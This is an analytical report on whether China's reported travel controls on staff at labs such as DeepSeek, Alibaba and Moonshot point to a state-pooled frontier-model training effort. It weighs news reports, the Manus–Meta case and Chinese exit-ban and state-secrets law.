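# Travel Limits and Staff Moves at Chinese AI Labs as Signs of a National Training Effort

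## What has to be judged

Since 2025 journalists have reported that Chinese authorities limit foreign travel by staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 a new regulation gave officials wider grounds for stopping people at the border. Some observers take these limits as a sign that the Chinese state is gathering its best AI researchers for one national project to train a frontier model, a large general-purpose AI system close to the most capable of its time. Others think the government is protecting technical secrets in the usual way. A single state project could use several companies' researchers and chips to train one model, probably out of public view, whereas the companies today publish papers and release many of their models for anyone to download.

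### The labs and who owns them

"Leading lab" covers any Chinese organisation that trains large general-purpose models at or near the level of the country's best. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm.

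Five of the leading labs are independent start-ups: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in Beijing, and MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai. Others are research teams inside large technology companies, such as Qwen at Alibaba, Seed at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Hunyuan at Tencent and MiMo at Xiaomi. Newspapers often use the loose nickname "AI tigers" for China's start-ups. The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026) applies it only to Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot.

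No Chinese lab is far ahead of the others. Arena is a website where users vote between answers from unnamed models. In its overall ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, the four highest-ranked Chinese models came from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. They placed between 22nd and 30th, within six points of each other, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. In the separate ranking for building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max came ninth, ahead of models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. Votes measure users' taste more than a model's ability, so the exact order matters less than the number of companies in the rankings.

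Ownership is harder to describe. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, used share registers to trace the five start-ups to their ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026 in its report *Built and Owned* (2026). The percentages refer to each lab's operating company in China, except for MiniMax and Z.ai, where they refer to the company listed in Hong Kong.

| Lab | Control | State holding | Technology companies among the shareholders |
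|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund | Tencent |
| Moonshot AI | Founder Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1%, across 18 government bodies | Tencent, Alibaba |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan |
| MiniMax | Co-founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
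| StepFun | No current figure; Jiang Daxin is chief executive | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; no figure | Tencent |

These holdings are a poor guide to whether the state directs the research. Moonshot's largest government shareholder is the national pension fund, which holds 7.4 per cent through other funds and is unlikely to decide who works on the next model. The state's share of DeepSeek is tiny, but WireScreen describes it as the only outside stake with voting rights. Tech Buzz China's newsletter article *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* instead reports that Liang holds all the voting rights.

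Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and still trains models that compete with theirs, so shared ownership does not mean that labs are working together. Whether these labs are turning into one project depends instead on where their people work and who sends them there.

### Why a few hundred people matter

The teams are small. Alibaba credited 177 contributors on its Qwen3 model, while Meta credited about three times as many on Llama 3 and Google more than 3,000 on Gemini 2.5, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. DeepSeek credited nearly 300 people on its V4 model of April 2026, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. Johnston and Zegart (2026) of the Hoover Institution, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, counted 356 authors across the company's seven main papers and found 31 of them on all seven. Author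 lists are an imperfect measure of staff, since a paper can omit employees and include outsiders, but these counts indicate teams of a few hundred people with a core of a few dozen.

The core staff know how to get more out of each chip. American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so Chinese labs depend heavily on better design. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them at any one step, because it sends each fragment of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Tech Buzz China reports that, with very long documents, V4-Pro needs roughly 27 per cent of the computation per fragment that its predecessor needed. Engineers who worked out such methods also remember what they tried and abandoned, which papers seldom record, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Luo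 Fuli, a key developer of DeepSeek's V2, now leads the MiMo team at Xiaomi.

Liang told investors in May 2026 that keeping the team stable "matters more than money or resources", but he had a reason to stress this, as he was also asking them not to poach his staff. Alibaba's conduct is perhaps better evidence of how much stability matters. When Lin Junyang, the technical head of Qwen, resigned in March 2026, Alibaba's chief executive addressed the staff at an emergency meeting about twelve hours later, as Cheng reported in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*.

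None of this makes any one researcher irreplaceable. Alibaba released Qwen4 Max without Lin. The supply of newcomers is also large, though experience is scarcer. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that six Chinese AI companies asked technical applicants for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace had never worked or studied outside China.

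A transfer of staff to a national project could easily escape notice, because its organisers might need only a few dozen experienced people from each lab. Few of those people would have to move house, since 93 per cent of the job postings that gave a location named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

### Three readings of the same events

A pooled national effort is one state-directed project that trains a frontier model with staff and computing power from several organisations that were rivals before. Four tests about people decide whether one exists:

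1. Staff from rival organisations work in one team.
2. One authority assigns them to it.
3. They work on one model.
4. Their former employers' competing projects shrink or stop.

All four have to hold, because each has an ordinary explanation when it appears alone. Researchers from different organisations often share a team at Chinese state laboratories, where many people hold posts at two institutions. A ministry could order a handful of specialists onto a security review. Several labs can build on the same model without coordinating, by downloading one that DeepSeek or Alibaba has released. And a company may cut its research because it is short of money. MiniMax had lost roughly 65 per cent of its market value since March 2026 when Tech Buzz China wrote about it in the summer, so if its research team shrank, a shortage of money would be the first explanation to check.

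The condition about former employers is the strictest. A pooled national effort in the full sense means that the state has ended some of the competition between labs and accepted the drawbacks. Someone could object that the condition is too strict, because it excludes some important cases. For example, the state might borrow twenty researchers from each of five labs to build a military model while all five labs carried on with their own. That would be an important discovery and would meet the other three conditions, but the labs would still be competing, and most of the country's talent would still be working for companies.

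Routine tightening means stricter control of people and information to prevent leaks and departures, while staff keep working for their existing employers. The case for this reading starts with a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which traced a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017 in which the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The leadership cracked down on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, relaxed after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and began to tighten again after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Provincial officials then reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

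An order to headhunters keeps a team where it is, which is the opposite of pooling, at least while the order stands. The cycle is also a weaker guide than it looks. In earlier rounds, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, but the Carnegie Endowment warned that they had diverged in 2025, with AI companies strong and the economy weak, which made future behaviour harder to predict from the past.

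Controls on technology have grown alongside the controls on people. In October 2026 the government proposed export restrictions on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Days later an account with ties to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The government is therefore treating the two as separate companies when it supervises their exports, though it could do this for their present models while planning a joint successor.

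A possibility between these two, which can be called listing, is that the state is identifying key people so that it could mobilise them later, but has not yet done so. Everybody stays in their job and the labs go on competing, but officials know whom they would call. Some reporting mentions a list of affected people. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that officials had begun to require approval for trips by the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, and that unnamed sources expected the list to grow. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that leading engineers now count as strategic assets, and that officials worried more about losing talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, a deal that Beijing later forced it to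 undo.

A list of lab staff is weak evidence of a national training effort, because enforcing travel limits also requires a list of names. The details recorded would reveal more about the list's purpose. Border officers need only names and passport numbers, while someone planning a mobilisation would also want to know each person's specialism, current work and possible replacements. Once preparations were complete, the state could move from listing staff to pooling them in a national effort within weeks, so evidence from last month might already be out of date.

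### What makes a sign informative

Suppose someone wonders whether the family next door is moving away. The family might instead be going on holiday, or having the house valued in case they want to sell next year. Suitcases in the hall fit a holiday at least as well as a move, so they are almost no evidence of a move. A holiday is a poor explanation for a visit from an estate agent, but a valuation explains it as well as a sale does. A removal van with the beds in it is strong evidence of a move, because families who are staying hardly ever hire one.

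A sign is informative when it is more likely under one reading than under the others, however alarming it looks. Forbidding a prominent researcher to leave the country is drastic, but it is weak evidence of a national training effort if the Chinese state does the same to many people who have nothing to do with AI. Judging a sign therefore requires a baseline, which is how often the sign appears when no pooled national effort exists. 吳 notes, for example, that China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Statisticians express the comparison as a likelihood ratio, but the reasoning works without calculating one.

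Repeated reports can make a sign look stronger than it is. The accounts by 吳 and InternetUA count once because both retell the same Bloomberg report, which relied on anonymous sources. The absence of a sign also matters more in some cases than in others. If rival labs visibly kept hiring and releasing their own models, that would be evidence against a pooled national effort, because such an effort should have disrupted their work. Finding no public trace of a thirty-person team in a closed building would mean much less, because such a team might not leave one.

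Three kinds of evidence about personnel are available. Travel limits, which range from having to ask permission before each trip to a ban enforced at the border, could show which people the state is anxious to keep, but not who they work for. Secondments, in which a person works temporarily for another organisation while keeping the original job, could show that staff from rival labs are working in one team. If the paperwork names the office that sent them, it could also show that they are under one authority. Recruitment from abroad could show whether returning researchers join a range of competing companies or a single state-run organisation.

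## Establishing which travel restrictions were reported

Almost everything known about travel limits on staff at Chinese AI labs comes from four news reports published between February 2025 and September 2026. The Wall Street Journal and the American technology news site The Information each published one, and Bloomberg published two. A fifth report, in the Financial Times, covers Manus, a start-up whose founders could not leave China while officials investigated its sale to Meta. All five rely on anonymous sources, and most of the officials and companies that journalists asked for comment did not reply.

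The reports describe five kinds of control, and newspapers tend to call any of them a travel ban. The first is official advice against travel, which an engineer may ignore at the risk of annoying officials. Under a reporting duty, the engineer must tell officials about a trip but does not need to wait for an answer. Travel approval requires permission before the trip. Under passport custody, the employer or an authority keeps the passport, and the engineer must get it back before travelling. An exit ban is an authority's decision that a particular person may not leave the country, and border officers enforce it even if the employer supports the trip.

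| Published | First publisher | Control | People affected | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Advice and a reporting duty | Leading AI founders and researchers | Unnamed people |
| March 2025 | The Information | Passport custody | Some key DeepSeek staff | Three unnamed people |
| 25 March 2026 | Financial Times | Exit ban | Two founders of Manus | Three unnamed people, two of whom described the ban |
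| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg | Travel approval | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Unnamed people |
| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg | Travel approval | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed people |

### From advice to permission

The Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Taipei Times (2025) dates the report to Friday 28 February, though some later accounts give 1 March. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, but no official ban. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that the advice also covered travel to American allies and people in other sensitive industries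 such as robotics, with an exception for absolutely necessary trips. It adds that business people who went to a Western country had to announce their plans beforehand and explain afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might give away confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. Neither fear concerns where the travellers work inside China.

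Advice from the Chinese state can be hard to decline. The founder of a major AI start-up reportedly cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from the authorities. In that case, the instructions were closer to a refusal of permission than to advice. The Journal also connected the policy with DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who turned down an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. That example is weaker because DeepSeek's R1 model had become world news only weeks earlier, and Liang may have had other reasons to stay at home.

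In March 2025 The Information reported a stricter control at a single company, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to NDTV's summary of the report, High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not go abroad without approval. The Information cited three anonymous sources, according to The Verge. The concern covered trade secrets and possible state secrets.

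It is unclear who decided to hold the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says the decision could have come from DeepSeek's management or from the Chinese authorities. A company with a suddenly famous product has its own reasons to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters, though holding their passports is a crude way to do it. Zhejiang officials reportedly screened investors, which suggests that the provincial government was already involved in DeepSeek's affairs but does not show that those officials also asked for the passports. The number of passports is also unknown, but it cannot have been large, since DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and The Verge mentions only "some key employees".

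Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026 was the first of the five to describe a state requirement for lab staff to ask permission to travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reproduces the opening, and ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) reproduces the full text. According to the report, government agencies had begun telling certain people in advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval from "relevant authorities" before travelling abroad. These people included founders, executives and researchers.

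Bloomberg's sources said that some engineers at private firms had been required to report their foreign trips "for some time", but had not necessarily needed permission. This matches the reporting requirement the Journal described fifteen months earlier. It is the only point about lab staff on which two newsrooms seem to have obtained similar information independently.

According to Bloomberg's sources, officials chose people by assessing how important each was to the country, "rather than just their seniority or place of employment". The word "just" suggests that rank and employer may also have counted, although headlines and summaries sometimes say that people were selected by strategic value and not by rank. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) still describes the criteria as unclear. If Bloomberg's sources are right, somebody in the government has judged which AI specialists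 matter most to the country. Like the list itself, that judgement would be useful for counter-intelligence as well as for organising a national training project.

The report of 28 September said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the Bloomberg text in The Business Times, says the rule covered even short trips and applied where officials considered the executive's work vital to state security. The requirement was "not an outright ban", and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it applied to the families of everyone already under travel approval. InternetUA reports that, according to two sources, agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips.

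According to Bloomberg, the rule is meant to stop know-how and information from reaching the United States. But it also covers spouses and children, few of whom can know much about training models, so it may have a second purpose. Keeping an executive's family in Beijing gives the executive a strong reason to return from a business trip. That would make the rule a measure against emigration, which a national training effort would hardly depend on. The rule also covers chip executives, which suggests that officials are protecting a range of technologies, although a state planning one large training run would want to keep its chip designers too.

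All the controls described in the five reports concern leaving China. None of the reports describes an order to join another organisation or work with a rival lab. This fits routine tightening only somewhat better than a pooled national effort, because the journalists were asking about travel and their sources may have known nothing about work assignments.

News from October to early December 2026 seems to include no reports of further restrictions on lab staff or their families, but the Manus founders' situation did change in those months.

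### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, launched it in March 2025 and raised money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark. In July 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and its team out of China, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), an article in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper.

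Meta bought Manus for $2 billion in December 2025 and said the start-up would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities quickly announced a review because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). From Beijing's point of view, a Chinese team had moved abroad and sold itself to an American competitor within six months.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both founders worked from Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports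 that three people told the Financial Times about the summons, but only two of them described the ban. The founders could still travel inside China, according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* (2026).

A reporter asked the foreign ministry about the ban the day after the Financial Times published its story. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). His reply neither confirmed nor denied the ban, and the foreign ministry was not running the investigation.

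On 27 April the planning agency's office for foreign investment security reviews publicly prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to reverse it. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase out the product, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. A week later the early Chinese investors were planning to pay the full $2 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *消息：中国投资者计划以20亿美元回购Manus* (2026). Tencent, Sequoia China and other investors eventually bought Meta's shares.

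Manus announced in August that it would soon be independent again. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said it had to delete data some users had generated since 29 December 2025 to satisfy regulators in certain countries. Less than a week later, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Xiao had told employees he intended to return to Singapore soon. Regulators still had to give final approval to the reversal of the sale.

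The ban has since ended, at least for Xiao. In October, informed sources told Lianhe Zaobao that the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both founders and that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released version 2.0 of its product. For Ji, the only evidence is what the newspaper's sources said. It is also unclear whether either founder must now get approval before each trip, since lifting an exit ban does not rule out such a requirement.

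On 8 October the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in new money at a valuation of $4 billion. The Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the venture capital firm IDG led the round, and Tencent, Sequoia China and ZhenFund also invested. Manus advertised 17 jobs the same day, all in Beijing, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes the company as reopening its office there. But as of 3 December it still had an office and more than a hundred staff in Singapore, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

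The founders' exit ban began during the investigation and ended around the time the sale was undone, which looks like pressure to reverse the deal. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they might face an investigation, so the ban would have been unsurprising in another industry. Afterwards the founders returned to running their company with investors' money, and nothing in the coverage suggests that officials asked them to work for the state.

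This is only weak evidence against a pooled national effort, because Lianhe Zaobao classes Manus among companies that build AI applications, and the organisers of a national training project would be more interested in people who train frontier models. The case is better evidence of what the government wanted from reversing the sale. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that regulators had achieved their aim of stopping the purchase and that the company's owners were now mainly Chinese investors.

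Bloomberg's sources said in May that the travel limits on lab staff were not necessarily linked to the Manus affair, although many articles present them as a consequence of it. In *怕都跑去美國？*, a September article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) found no evidence that Manus had directly caused the restrictions on AI staff and their families. The Manus founders were under an exit ban because of a specific transaction, whereas lab staff needed approval to travel because of their general importance.

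### How retellings changed the reports

Most people learned of these stories second-hand, from versions containing errors that matter for the question of a national effort. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, a retelling of Bloomberg's May 2026 report, dates the controls at DeepSeek to "earlier this year", but also places the first surrender of passports shortly after the release of R1 in January 2025. The mistake makes more than a year of events seem to have happened within a few months. As a result, a parent company's handling of passports in 2025 and a government approval scheme in 2026 look like two steps of one sudden campaign, roughly as they would in a mobilisation.

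The Next Web also writes, citing Bloomberg, that researchers at other private firms now have to surrender their passports. Bloomberg mentions passports only in connection with state-owned enterprises, which hold those of senior executives and Communist Party officials. The Next Web calls the arrangement an informal exit ban and suggests that it could reach several thousand researchers, but Bloomberg gave no number. The Next Web may have had its own information, but it names no other source for these claims.

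Other outlets described the approval requirement as a ban. The title of an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), means that the top AI experts may not travel abroad, but the text says they need a permit. A Globe and Mail article reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), says Beijing had "reportedly prevented" senior AI engineers from travelling, but those words link to a Reuters story about the approval requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* correctly refers to approval in its title but later to a "travel ban", and its first sentence reads as if everyone who works in AI at a private firm needed permission.

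Some retellings changed who had acted or on what basis. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying the Chinese government took the DeepSeek passports, but two sentences later says High-Flyer took them. In September, Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, ran a headline about the families of 涉密人員. This is the legal term for classified personnel, whose posts give them access to state secrets and who therefore face special rules on travel and resignation. Bloomberg's sources had said that officials considered the executives' work vital to state security, a looser description that could also fit executives without classified posts.

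These errors mostly make the controls look stricter, broader or more centrally directed than the original reports did. Someone who relied on headlines would therefore tend to overestimate how far the state had gone, however many they read.

### How far to trust each report

The exit ban on the Manus founders is the best supported of the reported restrictions. The Financial Times had two sources for it, Lianhe Zaobao later heard from its own sources that it had ended, and the public order of 27 April confirms an investigation of the kind the sources described. The ban very likely existed. It is less clear how many people it covered, because RTP writes of Xiao and "other members" of the management, which could mean more than two.

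The reporting duty is the next best supported, since both the Journal and Bloomberg described it. The Journal's account of advice to avoid the United States is also credible because it names the places where officials gave the warnings and includes specific cancelled plans. The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to questions about it.

The passport story comes from a single news outlet citing three people. That is decent evidence that High-Flyer held some passports in early 2025, but poor evidence of who gave the order, and the episode does not prove state control over DeepSeek's staff. Bloomberg's May 2026 report does not mention the DeepSeek passports, so it is unclear whether High-Flyer still has them.

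The claim about travel approval is the most important and has only moderate support. Bloomberg did not say how many people it had spoken to. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer a faxed request for comment, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond either. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. The companies' silence means little, because a Chinese company would have good reasons to avoid the subject whether or not the story was true.

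Bloomberg's September report makes its May report somewhat more likely to be right, but a report from another newsroom would be stronger support, because Bloomberg may have relied on the same sources both times. The rule for families is the least certain of the reported restrictions. It was new, only Bloomberg's sources described it, and they did not know how many families it covered.

Nobody outside the government seems to know which agency runs the approval scheme. Bloomberg wrote of "government agencies" and asked the industry ministry for comment, but that does not mean the ministry keeps the list. The answer matters because officials would find it harder to organise a national project from separate local lists than from one central list. The September report describes the families' approval as coming from Beijing, which points slightly towards a central office, although journalists often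 write "Beijing" to mean the Chinese state. The legal basis is equally unclear. Bloomberg treated the approval scheme as separate from State Council Order 841, the border regulation that took effect on 15 September. According to the Associated Press report *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), that order allows bans on leaving for certain violations of technology trade rules.

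The number of people under travel approval is also unknown. Bloomberg's descriptions would fit a list of a few dozen famous founders and scientists or a list of a thousand people. Since the list was due to grow, even a reliable count from May would probably be out of date.

The biggest gap in the reporting is how often officials refuse travel requests. Journalists do not seem to have reported a single refusal under the scheme, and Bloomberg's description would fit either a low or a high refusal rate. If officials refuse 2% of requests, the scheme is mostly a way of keeping track of people, but if they refuse 90%, it works almost like an exit ban for everyone on the list.

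Even an official count of refusals could mislead, because people who expect to be refused may never apply. A list of approved trips would be more useful. If it included many product managers but hardly any specialists in training large models, that would suggest the state was guarding that skill in particular, though it would not show whether those specialists had left their companies.

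## Working out which legal power is used

Chinese officials have several legal ways to keep a researcher in the country, and each would reveal something different about their aims. If they used the State Secrets Law, they would be treating the researcher's work as secret. If they used the border regulation that took effect in September 2026, they would be accusing the researcher of breaking a rule. An employer that holds passports may be acting on its own.

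| Instrument | Who decides | Trigger | Duration | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit ban under Order 841, Article 4 | State Council departments, such as the commerce ministry | Breaking export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | No fixed term | Written reasons and means of redress, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation |
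| Exit ban under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | State Council departments | Possible danger to national security or interests | No fixed term | The same, since 15 September 2026 |
| Travel approval under the State Secrets Law, Article 45 | "Relevant departments" | Holding a classified post | As long as the person holds the post | None in the article |
| Waiting period under the State Secrets Law, Article 46 | The employer, under state secrecy rules | Leaving a classified post | The law gives no length | None in the article |
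| Passport custody | Usually the employer | The employer's rules or an official request | Until the employer returns the passport | Depends on the employer |
| Limits on sending staff abroad under Order 837, Article 13 | Commerce and investment authorities | Transferring controlled technology abroad as part of an investment | As long as the controls apply | The duty falls on the investor, not the engineer |

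### What Order 841 requires

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order 841, which the government published on 31 July 2026. Seven of its 19 articles regulate agencies that help people with visas and other travel documents. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), deals mostly with safety warnings for travellers and mentions only that the order "refines restrictive measures".

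The ban that matters for AI staff is in one sentence of Article 4. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it applies to Chinese citizens who break the rules on export control or technology trade, "or other regulations", and whose conduct could put the country's industries or technology at risk. Article 4 also allows bans on people who obtained travel documents by fraud, crossed the border illegally or committed offences abroad that harmed national security. Those bans last six months to three years, but the technology ban has no time limit, as the lawyer Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*.

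Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the sentence about technology as applying only to a person who has committed a violation that may endanger industrial or technological security. In their view, nobody can lose the right to leave "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer", and Order 841 creates no new system of exit approval. If they are right, the order does not stop a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule from going on holiday in Japan.

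This is the natural reading of the text, but it protects engineers less than it seems to. Officials can ban someone for document fraud only after that person has been given administrative detention. The sentence about technology requires no earlier penalty, so the department that imposes the ban can apparently also decide that a violation took place. The words "or other regulations" leave open which rules count.

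The rules may also be easy to break. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access, a conversation or a portable device could carry controlled technology across the border. An engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a colleague in Singapore might commit a violation if the method were on a control list. The government's proposed export restrictions on AI technologies could add such methods to the list, and Article 4 would then cover more people without any change to its text.

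Some commentators read the order more broadly. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, concluded in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* that Article 4 provides a clear basis for banning people from leaving if they might endanger national security, even if they have not broken a specific rule. But CISTEC's own translation includes the violation as a condition, so its conclusion describes the older exit law better than the new order. On the news site Newtalk, 吳 also left out this condition and described the order as the legal source for later travel controls, although 黃 had included the condition on the same site two days earlier.

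In a question-and-answer text reposted by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026), officials explained the ban by mentioning people who leave the country and then illegally transfer technology overseas. Officials with that concern would want to stop engineers before they did anything wrong, which the wording of Article 4 does not allow.

In September the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion in China, tried to reassure the public that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to the Associated Press. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases would show how China applies the rules (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect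 'national security'*, 2026). No case involving a leading lab seems to have become public so far.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The authority can withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and border officers pass on only what the authority has told them to. An engineer could therefore discover a ban at the airport without learning the reason. Chinese administrative law generally lets people ask for official reconsideration or sue, but it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

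### The older law has a broader ground

The Exit and Entry Administration Law has been in force since July 2013, and Beijing Foreign Studies University hosts a copy in Chinese and English. Article 12 lists six grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving. Several are specific, such as an unfinished criminal sentence or a court order in a civil case. The fifth is far broader and allows a State Council department to stop anyone who, in its judgement, "may endanger national security or interests".

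This ground requires no violation and has no time limit, and the article does not define national interests. Article 65 requires the authority to lift a ban promptly once its grounds no longer exist, but sets no review date. The March 2026 ban on the Manus founders probably rested on this ground, because Order 841 did not yet exist and the planning agency that summoned them is a State Council department.

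Only a central government department can use this power, so officials in Zhejiang could not have banned DeepSeek's staff from leaving on this ground without Beijing. It also applies only to Chinese citizens. Article 28, which covers foreigners, lists criminal cases, court orders, unpaid wages and any other grounds in laws or regulations, but no general ground of national security. A Chinese-born researcher who had become an American citizen would therefore be harder to stop from leaving, at least on paper. Song and Guan add that China does not recognise dual nationality and that citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily acquire another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one.

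Under Article 89, leaving the country includes travelling from mainland China to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. An exit ban could therefore keep an executive of Z.ai or MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, from meeting investors there.

Song and Guan interpret Article 6 of Order 841 as a common procedure for exit bans imposed by different authorities. On this reading, since September people banned under the 2013 law should normally receive written reasons too. This may help few of them in practice, because officials who impose a ban on national security grounds can easily argue that explaining it would also affect national security.

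### Classified staff already need approval

Bloomberg described people who must ask permission before travelling, and did not suggest that they had broken a rule. The State Secrets Law has a similar requirement. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets the old and new Chinese texts side by side. Under Article 45, classified personnel need approval from the relevant departments before going abroad, and officials must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. The previous version of the law, which took effect in October 2010, contains the same rule, so the rule long predates concerns about Chinese language models.

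Under Article 46, people who leave a classified post enter a waiting period (脱密期) while their knowledge of secrets goes out of date. During this time they may not take a new job or go abroad in breach of the rules. The earlier law mentioned only jobs, and the revision that took effect in May 2024 added foreign travel. The article does not specify how long the period lasts. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that a regulation on carrying out the law, in force since September 2024, refined the requirements for people before, during and after their time in such posts.

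Officials could probably bring some AI researchers under these rules. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers secrets in science and technology whose leakage might harm national security and interests. The national secrecy administration decides what falls within that scope, either alone or with other central bodies. An unpublished training method or a system that a lab is building for the army could qualify.

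It is harder to see how officials could classify a leading lab's ordinary work. Information becomes a state secret only through a legal procedure, and companies need a licence for certain kinds of classified business. DeepSeek also publishes papers on its methods and has reportedly registered to release its models openly. Officials could still classify what the papers leave out, such as failed experiments or the exact mix of training data. The secrecy rules would then cover the engineers who knew those details, even though anyone could download the finished model.

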